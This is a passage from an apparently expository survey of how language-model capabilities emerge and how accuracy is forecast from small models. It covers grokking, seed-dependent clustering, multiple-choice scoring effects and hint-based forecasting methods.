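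For MMLU, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news mixed with exam questions. The copies again formed clusters. But the models had already learned a lot before the reset, so the experiment may show more about relearning how to answer multiple-choice questions than about acquiring the knowledge needed to answer them.

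### The largest loss on any token

A nonlinear change of scale can create or remove peaks in a distribution, so two clusters in exact-match accuracy could come from the scoring. Suppose the logits of the runs' accuracies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Then 23 per cent of runs score below 10 per cent, another 23 per cent score above 90, and only 11 per cent score between 40 and 60. A histogram of accuracy therefore has two peaks, although a histogram of the logits has one.

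Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced exact match with a score that takes the worst token in each correct answer and averages over the n test examples:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\;\max_i\left[-\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the loss on token i, given the correct tokens before it. This score has no cut-off. If the losses on a three-token answer are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, its score is 1.5, the largest of the three. As the third loss falls, the score falls with it until both reach 0.2. The second token then has the largest loss, so the slope of the score changes, but its value does not jump.

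The researchers avoided using the average loss because errors are rare and averaging can hide them. Suppose one model gives one token of a 40-token answer a probability of 0.01 and the rest a probability of 1, while another gives every token 0.891. Both have an average loss of 0.115, but under greedy decoding the second model gets the answer right and the first gets it wrong. The largest token loss distinguishes them, since it is 4.6 for the first model and 0.115 for the second.

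The two clusters remained under this score for addition. For counting, the low cluster spread into a wide bump above a long tail, so the evidence for two clusters is weaker there. The researchers also plotted the smallest token probability, which is less convincing because probabilities, like accuracies, can bunch up at 0 and 1. For question formation they used ordinary log-likelihood, and Hartigan's dip test, a statistical test for more than one peak, was significant.

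On MMLU, the weak copies formed distinct clusters when scored by log-likelihood but not by accuracy, because their accuracies were all about equally low. This runs against the usual expectation that continuous scores smooth results out. The distribution of the copies' loss on their training text had a single smooth peak, so copies with similar training loss can end up in different clusters. This makes it harder to tie an ability to a loss threshold.

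### Grokking and measures taken inside the network

The claim that log-likelihood improves smoothly while accuracy jumps also fails in some experiments that follow a single network through training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 in *Grokking*. Modular arithmetic wraps round like a clock, so 96 + 3 is 2 modulo 97. The network saw half of the division table and had to fill in the other half. It was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little ability on the other half until step 100,000 and came close to perfect there only near step one million. Power and colleagues named this delayed learning grokking.

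Loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. Log-likelihood was therefore getting worse for most of the delay before the improvement and gave no early sign of it. How sudden the improvement looks depends on the time axis. The published chart uses a logarithmic axis, but on a linear one the improvement from step 100,000 to one million would fill nine tenths of the width.

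Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a sharper case and worked out what happened inside the network. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent and the loss on them plunged. The finished network places numbers on circles and adds them as angles. For inputs a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score close to

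$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where k takes only five values and the α's are fixed weights. Every cosine reaches its peak when c is the correct answer, and at other values of c the waves partly cancel.

Nanda and colleagues then re-examined training with two new measures. Restricted loss keeps only the waves at those five frequencies in the network's output, which measures how well the new method works alone. Excluded loss removes those waves and is calculated on the training sums, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised. From 1,400 to 9,400, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and test loss dropped suddenly. The new method had formed well before any ordinary score of the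 outputs showed it.

A plateau like the one in grokking can occur without memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) saw one in networks given fresh examples at every step. Each example is a row of random signs, +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. The network must learn which signs are in the product, and predictions based on all but one of them are no better than guessing. Loss and error both stayed flat for a long time and then fell sharply, while the weights on the relevant inputs grew gradually.

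An idealised network from that paper shows why. It divides the inputs into groups with one relevant input each, takes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the sums. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With three groups and equal weights w starting at 1, this gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^2, \qquad w=\frac{1}{1-t}.$$

The irrelevant weights stay at 1. With 100 inputs per group, the error is approximately as follows.

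| Time t | Relevant weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.875 | 8 | 40.3% |
| 0.938 | 16 | 14.5% |
| 0.969 | 32 | 0.2% |

The weight's first doubling takes half the total time, and each later doubling is faster than the one before. The weight w grows continuously but at an increasing rate, while −1/w rises at a constant rate. For such networks with three or more groups, Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups grow, the share of the time before perfect accuracy spent at an error of 49 per cent or more approaches 100 per cent.

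*Emergent abilities and grokking* places the parity result alongside Schaeffer and colleagues' critique, since both put a gradual curve next to an abrupt one. Schaeffer and colleagues found their gradual curve by marking the same outputs more leniently, whereas Barak and colleagues had to look at the weights. Grokking and parity refute the general idea that some log-likelihood of the right answer will always reveal progress before accuracy does, but they don't refute the formula for GPT-3's arithmetic, which concerns average loss across model sizes.

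Measures inside the network also have limits as early warnings. Nanda and colleagues derived theirs from the finished network and say they could not predict when the transition would come. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that nearly all evidence for such warnings still comes from looking back over completed training runs.

### Training time, model size and single questions

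A jump can occur during one training run, between finished models of different sizes, or in the probability of the right answer to a single question. The grokking and parity results above concern jumps during training. The counting and addition experiments compare models of different sizes, and the MMLU experiment mostly varies the training text.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. They tested single prompts, such as a string of digits that the model had to repeat. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different point in training for each seed. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. On the repetition prompt, some small models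 never made the jump, but all ten seeds did at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

These results suggest how a sudden jump during training can produce clusters across seeds. Runs that have jumped by the time training stops form the high-scoring cluster, and the rest form the low-scoring one. If larger models tend to jump earlier, a larger share of their runs will be in the high-scoring cluster when training stops.

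The probability curves alone are weaker evidence of abruptness than they look, because a steady rise in log-likelihood also looks flat and then steep when plotted as a probability. An intervention by Baherwani and colleagues provides better evidence. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after a jump into the one just before recovered most of the gain, so something specific in the network had changed between the two.

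Different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, even within one model. A benchmark that averages hundreds of questions can therefore rise smoothly while the answers to individual questions change abruptly. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested the same family of 50 runs on standard benchmarks and found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose training loss had spiked. But models of the same size trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of that disagreement may come from guessing, since every model scored near chance on four of the eight tests. Those four tests also could not have revealed a cluster of high-scoring runs.

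The timing of some sudden gains varies little with the seed. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, form abruptly during training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that they formed at nearly the same point under three different seeds, and that a formula based on batch size and context length predicted the timing well.

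It is unclear how much of this applies to leading models. The largest networks in the counting and addition experiments have roughly 50 million parameters, and the Pythia runs stop at 410 million. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds, but the checkpoints are not public. Grokking experiments also repeat a small dataset thousands of times, unlike ordinary pretraining, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative conclusions from these experiments carry over. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic, so it depends heavily on how researchers set up the training. The small experiments show that jumps can remain under a continuous score and that chance can determine where they appear. Measuring how often either happens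 in a leading model would require training that model many times.

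## How multiple-choice scoring turns smooth log-likelihoods into erratic accuracy

As language models grow, the log-likelihood of the right answer to a multiple-choice question usually rises steadily, but the mark for that question may switch from right to wrong and back. In their 2023 *Mirage* paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed apparent jumps in ability to nonlinear and all-or-nothing scoring. All three also worked on *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), which looked for the scoring step where the regularity disappears and attributed most of the loss to changes in the probability that models give to the wrong options.

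### From log-likelihood to accuracy on one question

Take a question with four options. An evaluation program adds each option to the question in turn and reads off the probability that the model would continue with exactly that text. Call these probabilities P₁ to P₄, and let P_R be the one for the right option. They are usually small and don't add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to every other text it could write. The program then calculates

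$$\log P_R \;\to\; P_R \;\to\; s_R=\frac{P_R}{P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4} \;\to\; \text{accuracy or Brier score}.$$

Here s_R is the right option's share of the total probability the model gives to the four options. Accuracy (the multiple-choice grade) and the Brier score both use the four options' shares, not their original probabilities.

Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.04, but also raises that of one wrong option from 0.015 to 0.05. The other two options stay at 0.005 each.

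| Score for the question | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right option | −3.91 | −3.22 | better |
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 | better |
| Its share among the four options | 44% | 40% | worse |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.444 | 0.615 | worse |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | worse |

Taking the logit of the share doesn't repair the damage. Some algebra gives

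$$\text{logit}(s_R) = \log P_R - \log\Big(\sum_{\text{wrong } i} P_i\Big),$$

so the logit is the log-likelihood minus a term for the wrong options. In the example the log-likelihood rises by 0.69, but the term for the wrong options rises by 0.88, and the logit falls from −0.22 to −0.41.

Many evaluations also adjust for the length of the options, since longer text is nearly always less probable. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a version that divides each option's log-likelihood by its number of characters. If the right option has 10 characters and a log-likelihood of −12, and a wrong one has 20 characters and −16, the right option scores higher on the raw figures but lower per character (−1.2 against −0.8). The adjustment can therefore change the mark even when the model stays the same.

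### Correlations with compute, question by question

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MathQA, RACE and MMLU. They analysed MMLU's 57 subjects separately and arranged the models in series of increasing training compute.

| Series | What increases | Models or checkpoints | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Size | 9 | 14 million to 12 billion parameters |
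| Cerebras-GPT | Size and training text | 7 | 111 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Pythia-12B | Training text | 8 | 2 million to 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo-7B | Training text | 7 | 4 billion to 2.4 trillion tokens |
| INCITE-7B | Training text | 6 | 240 billion to 1 trillion tokens |
| LLM360 Amber | Training text | 13 | 0 to 1.26 trillion tokens |

For every question and model family, the researchers calculated how strongly each score correlates with compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the log-likelihood of the right option had a Spearman correlation above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of the questions in every model family. The probability of the right option gave the same result. When they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, only 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score changed the correlations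 little, but switching to accuracy lowered them further.

The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues checked all combinations of benchmark, model series and summary statistic. The scores kept this order, from log-likelihood down to accuracy, at least 82.4 per cent of the time with Pearson's coefficient, 85.6 per cent with Spearman's and 90.4 per cent with Kendall's, which also uses only ranks.

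The four summary statistics are the mean correlation, the median, the area under the curve that gives the share of questions above each possible threshold, and the distance from a perfect result. The area always equals the mean plus one, and the distance, in its usual form, also depends only on the mean, so there are in effect two separate statistics, the mean and the median.

The series are also short, though luck can't explain the main result. With seven checkpoints, a score unrelated to compute would have a Spearman correlation above 0.75 only about 2 per cent of the time. A more serious limit is that four of the six series follow a single model through training, so much of the evidence concerns longer training rather than larger models. Schaeffer and colleagues found the INCITE series a slight outlier and suspected that benchmark questions had leaked into its training text, but the series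 covers only a fourfold range of compute, which might also explain the difference.

A low correlation doesn't always mean that a score is erratic. If larger models increasingly favour a wrong option, the right option's share falls steadily and its correlation with compute is close to −1, yet the 40 per cent figure counts this against the benchmark. Performance does sometimes fall with scale. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) divided questions by difficulty and found that accuracy on easy and hard questions can move in opposite directions while the average stays flat. On one BIG-Bench task about analogies, overall accuracy declined slightly as models grew, although it had already begun to rise on two of the easier groups of questions.

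The last drop, from share to accuracy, occurs partly because accuracy on a single question has only two values, so it can't fully match a ranking of eight checkpoints. Even if a question goes from wrong to right just once and then stays right, the Spearman correlation is 0.87 when the switch comes in the middle and only 0.58 when it comes between the first two checkpoints. This doesn't explain the earlier drop, from 90 per cent of questions to 40, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

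### Why the wrong options do the damage

Converting log-likelihoods to probabilities is strongly nonlinear but preserves the order of the models, so rank correlations such as Spearman's stay the same. Pearson's correlation, which measures linear association, can fall. If four models evenly spaced in log compute have log-likelihoods of −8, −6, −4 and −2, Pearson's correlation with log compute is 1. For the corresponding probabilities it is 0.84, while Spearman's is still 1.

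The share is also a nonlinear function of P_R, but if the wrong options' probabilities were the same for every model, it would rise whenever P_R rose, so this step would also preserve the models' ranks. The ranks change because the wrong options' probabilities differ between models, and the log-likelihood of the right option does not contain that information.

Two smooth log-likelihoods can produce an erratic mark because the mark depends on the difference between them. Suppose the log-likelihood of the right option rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, with random deviations of about 0.3, and that of the strongest wrong option rises by 0.9, with independent deviations of the same size. Each trend is about three times the size of its noise. The difference rises by only 0.1 per tenfold increase and has deviations of about 0.42, so its noise is about four times its trend. Subtraction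 cancels most of the trend because the options share it, but the deviations are independent and don't cancel.

On a four-option question, a model is always marked wrong if the correct option has less than a quarter of the probability assigned to the options, because a wrong option must then have more. If the correct option's share is between a quarter and a half, the mark depends on how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. Many shares are in this range when a model is only beginning to do better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues slightly overstate the uncertainty when they conclude that we can infer little about accuracy from a share below one half.

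Nonlinear scoring can make steady progress look flat and then steep, as exact match does with long sums, and a suitable transform may straighten such a curve. But if a score rises, falls and rises again while the underlying quantity only rises, nonlinear scoring alone can't be the cause, though fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong options can. No transform of accuracy, or of the correct option's share of the probability, will undo the effect of those fluctuations, because neither figure includes the probability of each option.

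Switching to the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the *Mirage* paper, but that score is calculated from the shares, which the wrong options have already made less predictable. The two findings are compatible because one concerns the shape of an average curve and the other concerns how regular the results on single questions are. A continuous score may therefore remove a sudden jump without making the next model's answers easier to predict.

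### Right and wrong options rise together

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the probability of the right option against that of the wrong ones and found that, on several benchmarks, both tend to rise with compute. But at any given probability for the right option, the probability on wrong options varies by many orders of magnitude.

It makes sense that the log-likelihoods of right and wrong options rise together, because wrong options are usually sensible phrases on the right subject, written in the style of an exam, and a better model of text assigns all of them a higher probability than a weaker model does. If a larger model made all four options ten times as probable, the log-likelihood of the right one would rise by 2.30, but its share of the four options' total probability would not change. Wei and colleagues had restricted LaMDA's probabilities to the listed options, so the options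 could not all gain probability at once on any one question. LaMDA's log-likelihoods for right and wrong options still rose together because its probabilities became less extreme.

Changing only the wording of the options can have a similar effect. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares scores for the original options with scores for the paraphrase of each option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On easier science questions in English, paraphrasing raised a 1-billion-parameter model's log-likelihoods by an average of 1.50 for right options and 1.79 for wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, even though a rise of 1.50 makes a text about four and a half times as probable. On harder questions in Spanish, right options gained slightly more than wrong ones, 1.83 against 1.71, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points.

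Log-likelihood may therefore be so regular partly for reasons that have little to do with knowing the answer. Independent evidence comes from *DataDecide*, for which Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models with up to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text. They tested which scores on small models best predict which of two collections will produce the more accurate large model. On five of ten multiple-choice tests, the plain probability of the right option predicted this better at small sizes than either accuracy or continuous scores that penalise probability on wrong options. On the other tests, the choice of score made little difference.

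This fits the account of how wrong options interfere, but another result complicates it. The total probability of all the options worked about as well as the probability of the right one, even though the total contains no information about which option is right. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may indicate how much text on the subject a model has seen. Once compute was within a factor of ten of the large models', accuracy and the scores that compare the right option with the wrong ones tended to overtake both plain probabilities. Leaving out the wrong options thus gives a steadier score, but of something related to the ability rather than what the test measures, which is whether the model prefers the right answer to particular alternatives. Near the target size, that preference seems to be the better guide.

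### What a forecast would need

To predict the mark on a single question, a forecaster needs a trend for every option. In the example with four options, suppose the larger model has ten times the compute of the smaller one and log-likelihoods follow straight lines between them. The right option starts 0.29 ahead of the most likely wrong option but gains only 0.69 per tenfold increase in compute, while the wrong option gains 1.20. The wrong option therefore overtakes it after 0.56 of a tenfold increase, or at about 3.7 times the original compute. If the wrong option gained 0.80 instead, the right option would stay ahead for 2.7 tenfold increases, or until nearly 500 times the original compute. If it gained 0.60, it would never catch up. Modest errors in the slopes can therefore change the compute at which the predicted answer switches by a factor of a hundred, or remove the switch entirely.

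Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting such trends for each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether this would work given how widely the probabilities vary. They examined complete series and did not try to forecast large models from small ones. High correlation is also a weak form of predictability, because a score that rises at every checkpoint has a Spearman correlation of 1 even if it rises slowly for eight checkpoints and then jumps at the ninth.

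They also argue that fluctuations in the wrong options' likelihoods don't average out over a benchmark. Suppose the right option's lead over its strongest rival, in log-likelihood, is normally distributed across questions with a mean of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, the model gets 69 per cent of the questions right. If it is 2, the model gets 60 per cent right, even though the average lead is the same.

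But accuracy in this example is Φ(mean lead/standard deviation of the leads), so it will change smoothly if the mean and standard deviation do, even if results on single questions are erratic. The probit of accuracy is then the mean lead divided by the standard deviation. A forecast of average accuracy can therefore work without predicting how every wrong option changes, as long as it captures how the leads are distributed.

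### Ranked options, written answers and agents

All of this applies to tests in which a program ranks fixed options by probability, which researchers still use widely for models that have had only pretraining. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) scores HellaSwag, ARC and PIQA by choosing among options, but scores the programming tests HumanEval+ and MBPP and the trivia test TriviaQA from text the model writes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, likewise puts multiple-choice, generated-answer, maths and code tests in separate groups.

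Multiple-choice questions aren't always scored this way. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 questions on graduate-level mathematics with three options each. They ranked the options by log-likelihood for open models, but had to mark the written answers of closed models such as GPT-5, because outsiders can't access the necessary probabilities. If a model reasons at length before it names an option, the probabilities it would have given the options at the start may have little bearing on its final choice.

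When a model writes an answer instead of choosing from a list, and the answer is sampled, its success rate doesn't depend on how it divides the remaining probability among wrong answers. That division matters under greedy decoding, because a correct token must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary at each step.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied the sampling case with Pythia models on school maths problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. They measured the chance of at least one success in k attempts and related it to the probability the model gave a reference solution. On GSM8K, the constants in the fitted formula hardly changed even when the fit used only models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were only about as accurate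 as those from compute alone. It is also not obvious why the probability of one particular solution should track success when a problem may have a vast number of valid solutions.

Small models usually score near zero when they have to write out answers, a problem van Adrichem and colleagues stress. A probability score can help here, even though there are no wrong options to remove. *Signal and Noise* (2025) divides how well a benchmark separates models by how much their scores fluctuate at random. Replacing the usual score with the log-likelihood of the correct answer per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. In Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, small models' accuracy on two programming tests was almost useless for picking the better training text, but choosing by the probability the models gave to correct solutions was right about 80 per cent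 of the time.

On two maths tests, the same change helped only when the researchers also judged the large models by probability instead of accuracy. Models with 1 billion parameters probably solve too few of those problems for their accuracy to give a reliable ranking. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target this way is justified, since users want a model to solve problems, not just assign high probability to reference solutions.

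Agent tasks differ even more from tests with ranked options. An agent that repairs a program may issue dozens of commands, each depending on the result of the previous one. It may succeed in a very different way from the recorded solution, so the probability of that solution can be tiny even for a very capable agent. Schaeffer and colleagues restrict their conclusions to ranked options, and suggest that tests of generated output may have comparable steps between the loss and the final score.

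## Forecasting a large model's accuracy from small models

Forecasting is a practical test of a transform. Researchers fit a curve to the scores of small models, extend it to a larger model and compare the forecast with the larger model's actual score. The logit and the log-log transform put models in the same order, so ranking the models can't show which transform is better. But straight lines on the two scales predict different accuracies for the next model, and one prediction may be closer to the actual score. If a straight line against log compute forecasts well, equal steps on that scale correspond to equal multiples of compute, though not necessarily to equal gains in ability.

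### Measuring very low pass rates

The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The predictions came from models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used the formula

$$-\,\text{mean}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k},$$

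where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so every model has to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

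OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate, which doesn't determine accuracy when problems vary in difficulty. Grouping the problems by difficulty makes this less of an issue. OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task that is hard to forecast. Accuracy on it had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a way to measure the tiny pass rates that such forecasts need. They let a model attempt a question until it had succeeded a set number of times, either one or two, and divided that number by the number of attempts. They gave up after about 100,000 attempts. They kept the original score and measured smaller values of it, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues replaced exact match with a more lenient score.

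With so few successes, the estimate is too high on average. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, sampling until the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7 per cent, because an early success by chance gives a very high estimate. Hu and colleagues measured the large model in the same way, so the forecast and its target share much of this bias.

They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used those with up to 1.5 billion to forecast the accuracy of the largest. They fitted the power law for the logarithm of accuracy, which is a straight line on the log-log scale. One version fitted a single curve to the whole test, while the other fitted a curve to each question, using the loss on the correct answer when a question was too hard for the small models.

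| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (models trained on code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (code and general text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the forecast was off by only 0.05 per cent of the actual rate. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that others had cited as emergent, the same method was off by 19 per cent. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, with training text growing in proportion to model size.

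Better measurement did not make every task follow the law. On eight BIG-Bench tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, Hu and colleagues found that five improved faster and faster even on the log-log scale. The other three were so hard for the smallest models that 100,000 attempts could yield no success. The tests had only 20 questions each, but the acceleration is a problem for the idea that emergence comes from tasks with many steps. Suppose success needs two steps, and each follows the power law with its own exponent. Then

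$$-\log P = c_1 N^{-\alpha_1} + c_2 N^{-\alpha_2}.$$

As the number of parameters N grows, the term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so the slower term increasingly determines the rate of improvement, and progress on the log-log scale slows down. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a network may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over, which makes progress accelerate. This explanation fitted their curves better, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the networks.

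### One step or two

Small models' log-likelihoods can improve while their accuracy stays at chance, so *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) forecasts accuracy in two steps. Meta's developers first fitted a straight line relating training compute to the normalised log-likelihood of the correct answers. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating log-likelihood to accuracy. The second fit also included the older Llama 2 models, which had used more training compute than the small models and could show where accuracy rises.

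Krajewski and colleagues argue for predicting accuracy directly from compute. Their 130 training runs covered 48 compute budgets and five ratios of training tokens to parameters, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. For the main forecasts, they kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and corrected multiple-choice scores for guessing. They then fitted their law relating accuracy Q to compute C, −log Q = A/C^α, to each of their twelve benchmarks. They used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the fit and forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

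The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. When scores are low, an error that is small in points can be large relative to the score. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was 1.5 points, which was 13 per cent of the score.

A separate comparison included two-step forecasts, which first predict log-likelihood and then use either a straight line or a logistic curve to predict accuracy from it.

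| Method | Typical error on the fitted runs (points) | Average error on larger models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in log accuracy | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Broken power law | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, logistic curve | 1.7 | 4.7 |

(The first column of errors is a root mean square and the second a mean absolute error, so they are comparable down a column but not across a row.)

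Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor two-step forecasts to compounding errors. Suppose accuracy follows a logistic curve in the loss on the correct answer, and the logit falls by 10 for each unit increase in loss. If the first step overestimates the loss by 0.05, the predicted logit is 0.5 too low. A model whose true accuracy is 50 per cent is then forecast to score 38 per cent, even if the second step's curve is exactly right. Any error in that curve adds to the first. An error in the loss changes the forecast most where the curve is steep, which is where a forecast of a sudden gain needs to be most precise.

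The direct method avoids this problem but needs small models that already score well enough to fit. Krajewski and colleagues required scores at least five points above chance. If α were 0.3, raising accuracy from 5 to 50 per cent would take about 130 times as much compute. A developer whose largest trial run used a thousandth of the target's compute would then have no usable scores to fit. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks.

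A large gap in compute also made forecasting harder in a study of written answers. To forecast the largest Pythia model's success rate on GSM8K from compute, Schaeffer and colleagues needed models within a factor of about 100 of its compute. To forecast its chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, they needed models within a factor of about 30.

### Hints that lift small models off the floor

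Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to use models on the flat part of the curve to forecast a jump. Their main test case was Delphi, an open series of language models. Every model trained with fewer than 10²² FLOPs scores between 0.5 and 2 per cent on GSM8K, so the five-point rule would exclude them all. The largest model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, scores 25.9 per cent.

According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss of the largest model in this series, using 300 times less compute. But when van Adrichem and colleagues used a two-step method to forecast GSM8K accuracy from the small models alone, the forecast was almost flat at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. A sigmoid fitted to scores near zero contains little information about where the rise begins. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the sigmoid,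 but small errors in the predicted loss on the solutions still caused large errors in accuracy. A developer training the strongest model in the world would have no such models to add.

Hints let small models solve some of the problems. Truncation shows the model only the first part of a worked solution, and masking hides words throughout the solution. Logit mixing uses a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. At each token, logit mixing adds H times the teacher's scores to those of the model under test, where H is the hint level. H = 0 is the ordinary benchmark.

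Van Adrichem and colleagues then fit one surface to all models and hint levels:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\!\Big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\Big),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve, F is a floor, and L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits. The formula treats help as a substitute for compute, with one unit of H worth β₂/β₁ tenfold increases. Suppose a certain hint is worth 2.5 tenfold increases, and a model with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 20 per cent with it. The formula then gives 20 per cent without the hint at about 3 × 10²² FLOPs. The ordinary forecast comes from setting H to zero.

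With logit mixing, a forecast fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs came within 3 points of the largest model's accuracy of 25.9 per cent, although that model had a thousand times more compute. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOPs. When fitted to only the three smallest models, the standard sigmoid was too high. Across nine choices of which models to fit, the logit-mixing forecast missed by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at worst.

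Standard forecasts from scores near zero are unstable because they depend on a few lucky answers. If models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters are tested 600 times each, and the smaller gets one answer right and the larger three, a straight line in logits predicts 10 per cent for a model with 32 billion parameters. If the larger gets six right instead, the prediction rises to 60 per cent. Similarly, on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, a standard curve through the two smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 per cent. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts was off by 3 percentage points.

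Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this with other families of finished models from Alibaba and Google, on AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The hinted average beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. The main comparisons exclude families in which all models scored zero or all scored above zero, so they focus on cases where hints could be expected to help.

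The method can fail in several ways. Most of Delphi's compute budgets originally had one training run, and with only those runs the average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points. Training extra copies from different random seeds reduced it to 3.3 points. On Delphi, forecasts were too low with masking alone and too high with truncation alone, so averaging the two works partly because their errors cancel. Models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12 per cent under truncation, even when they saw the entire solution. Under masking, the assumption of a constant exchange rate between hints and compute also holds less well near the floor.

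Logit mixing depends heavily on the teacher. For the Qwen2.5 family, which lacked a suitable outside teacher, the researchers used its second-largest model as the teacher. With this teacher, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The smaller models' raw token scores were less spread out, so the teacher's scores outweighed them more often. Rescaling the teacher's scores reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this remedy after seeing the problem.

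Some kinds of help give a forecaster no information at all. Suppose a program supplies the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try. A model with ordinary accuracy a then scores

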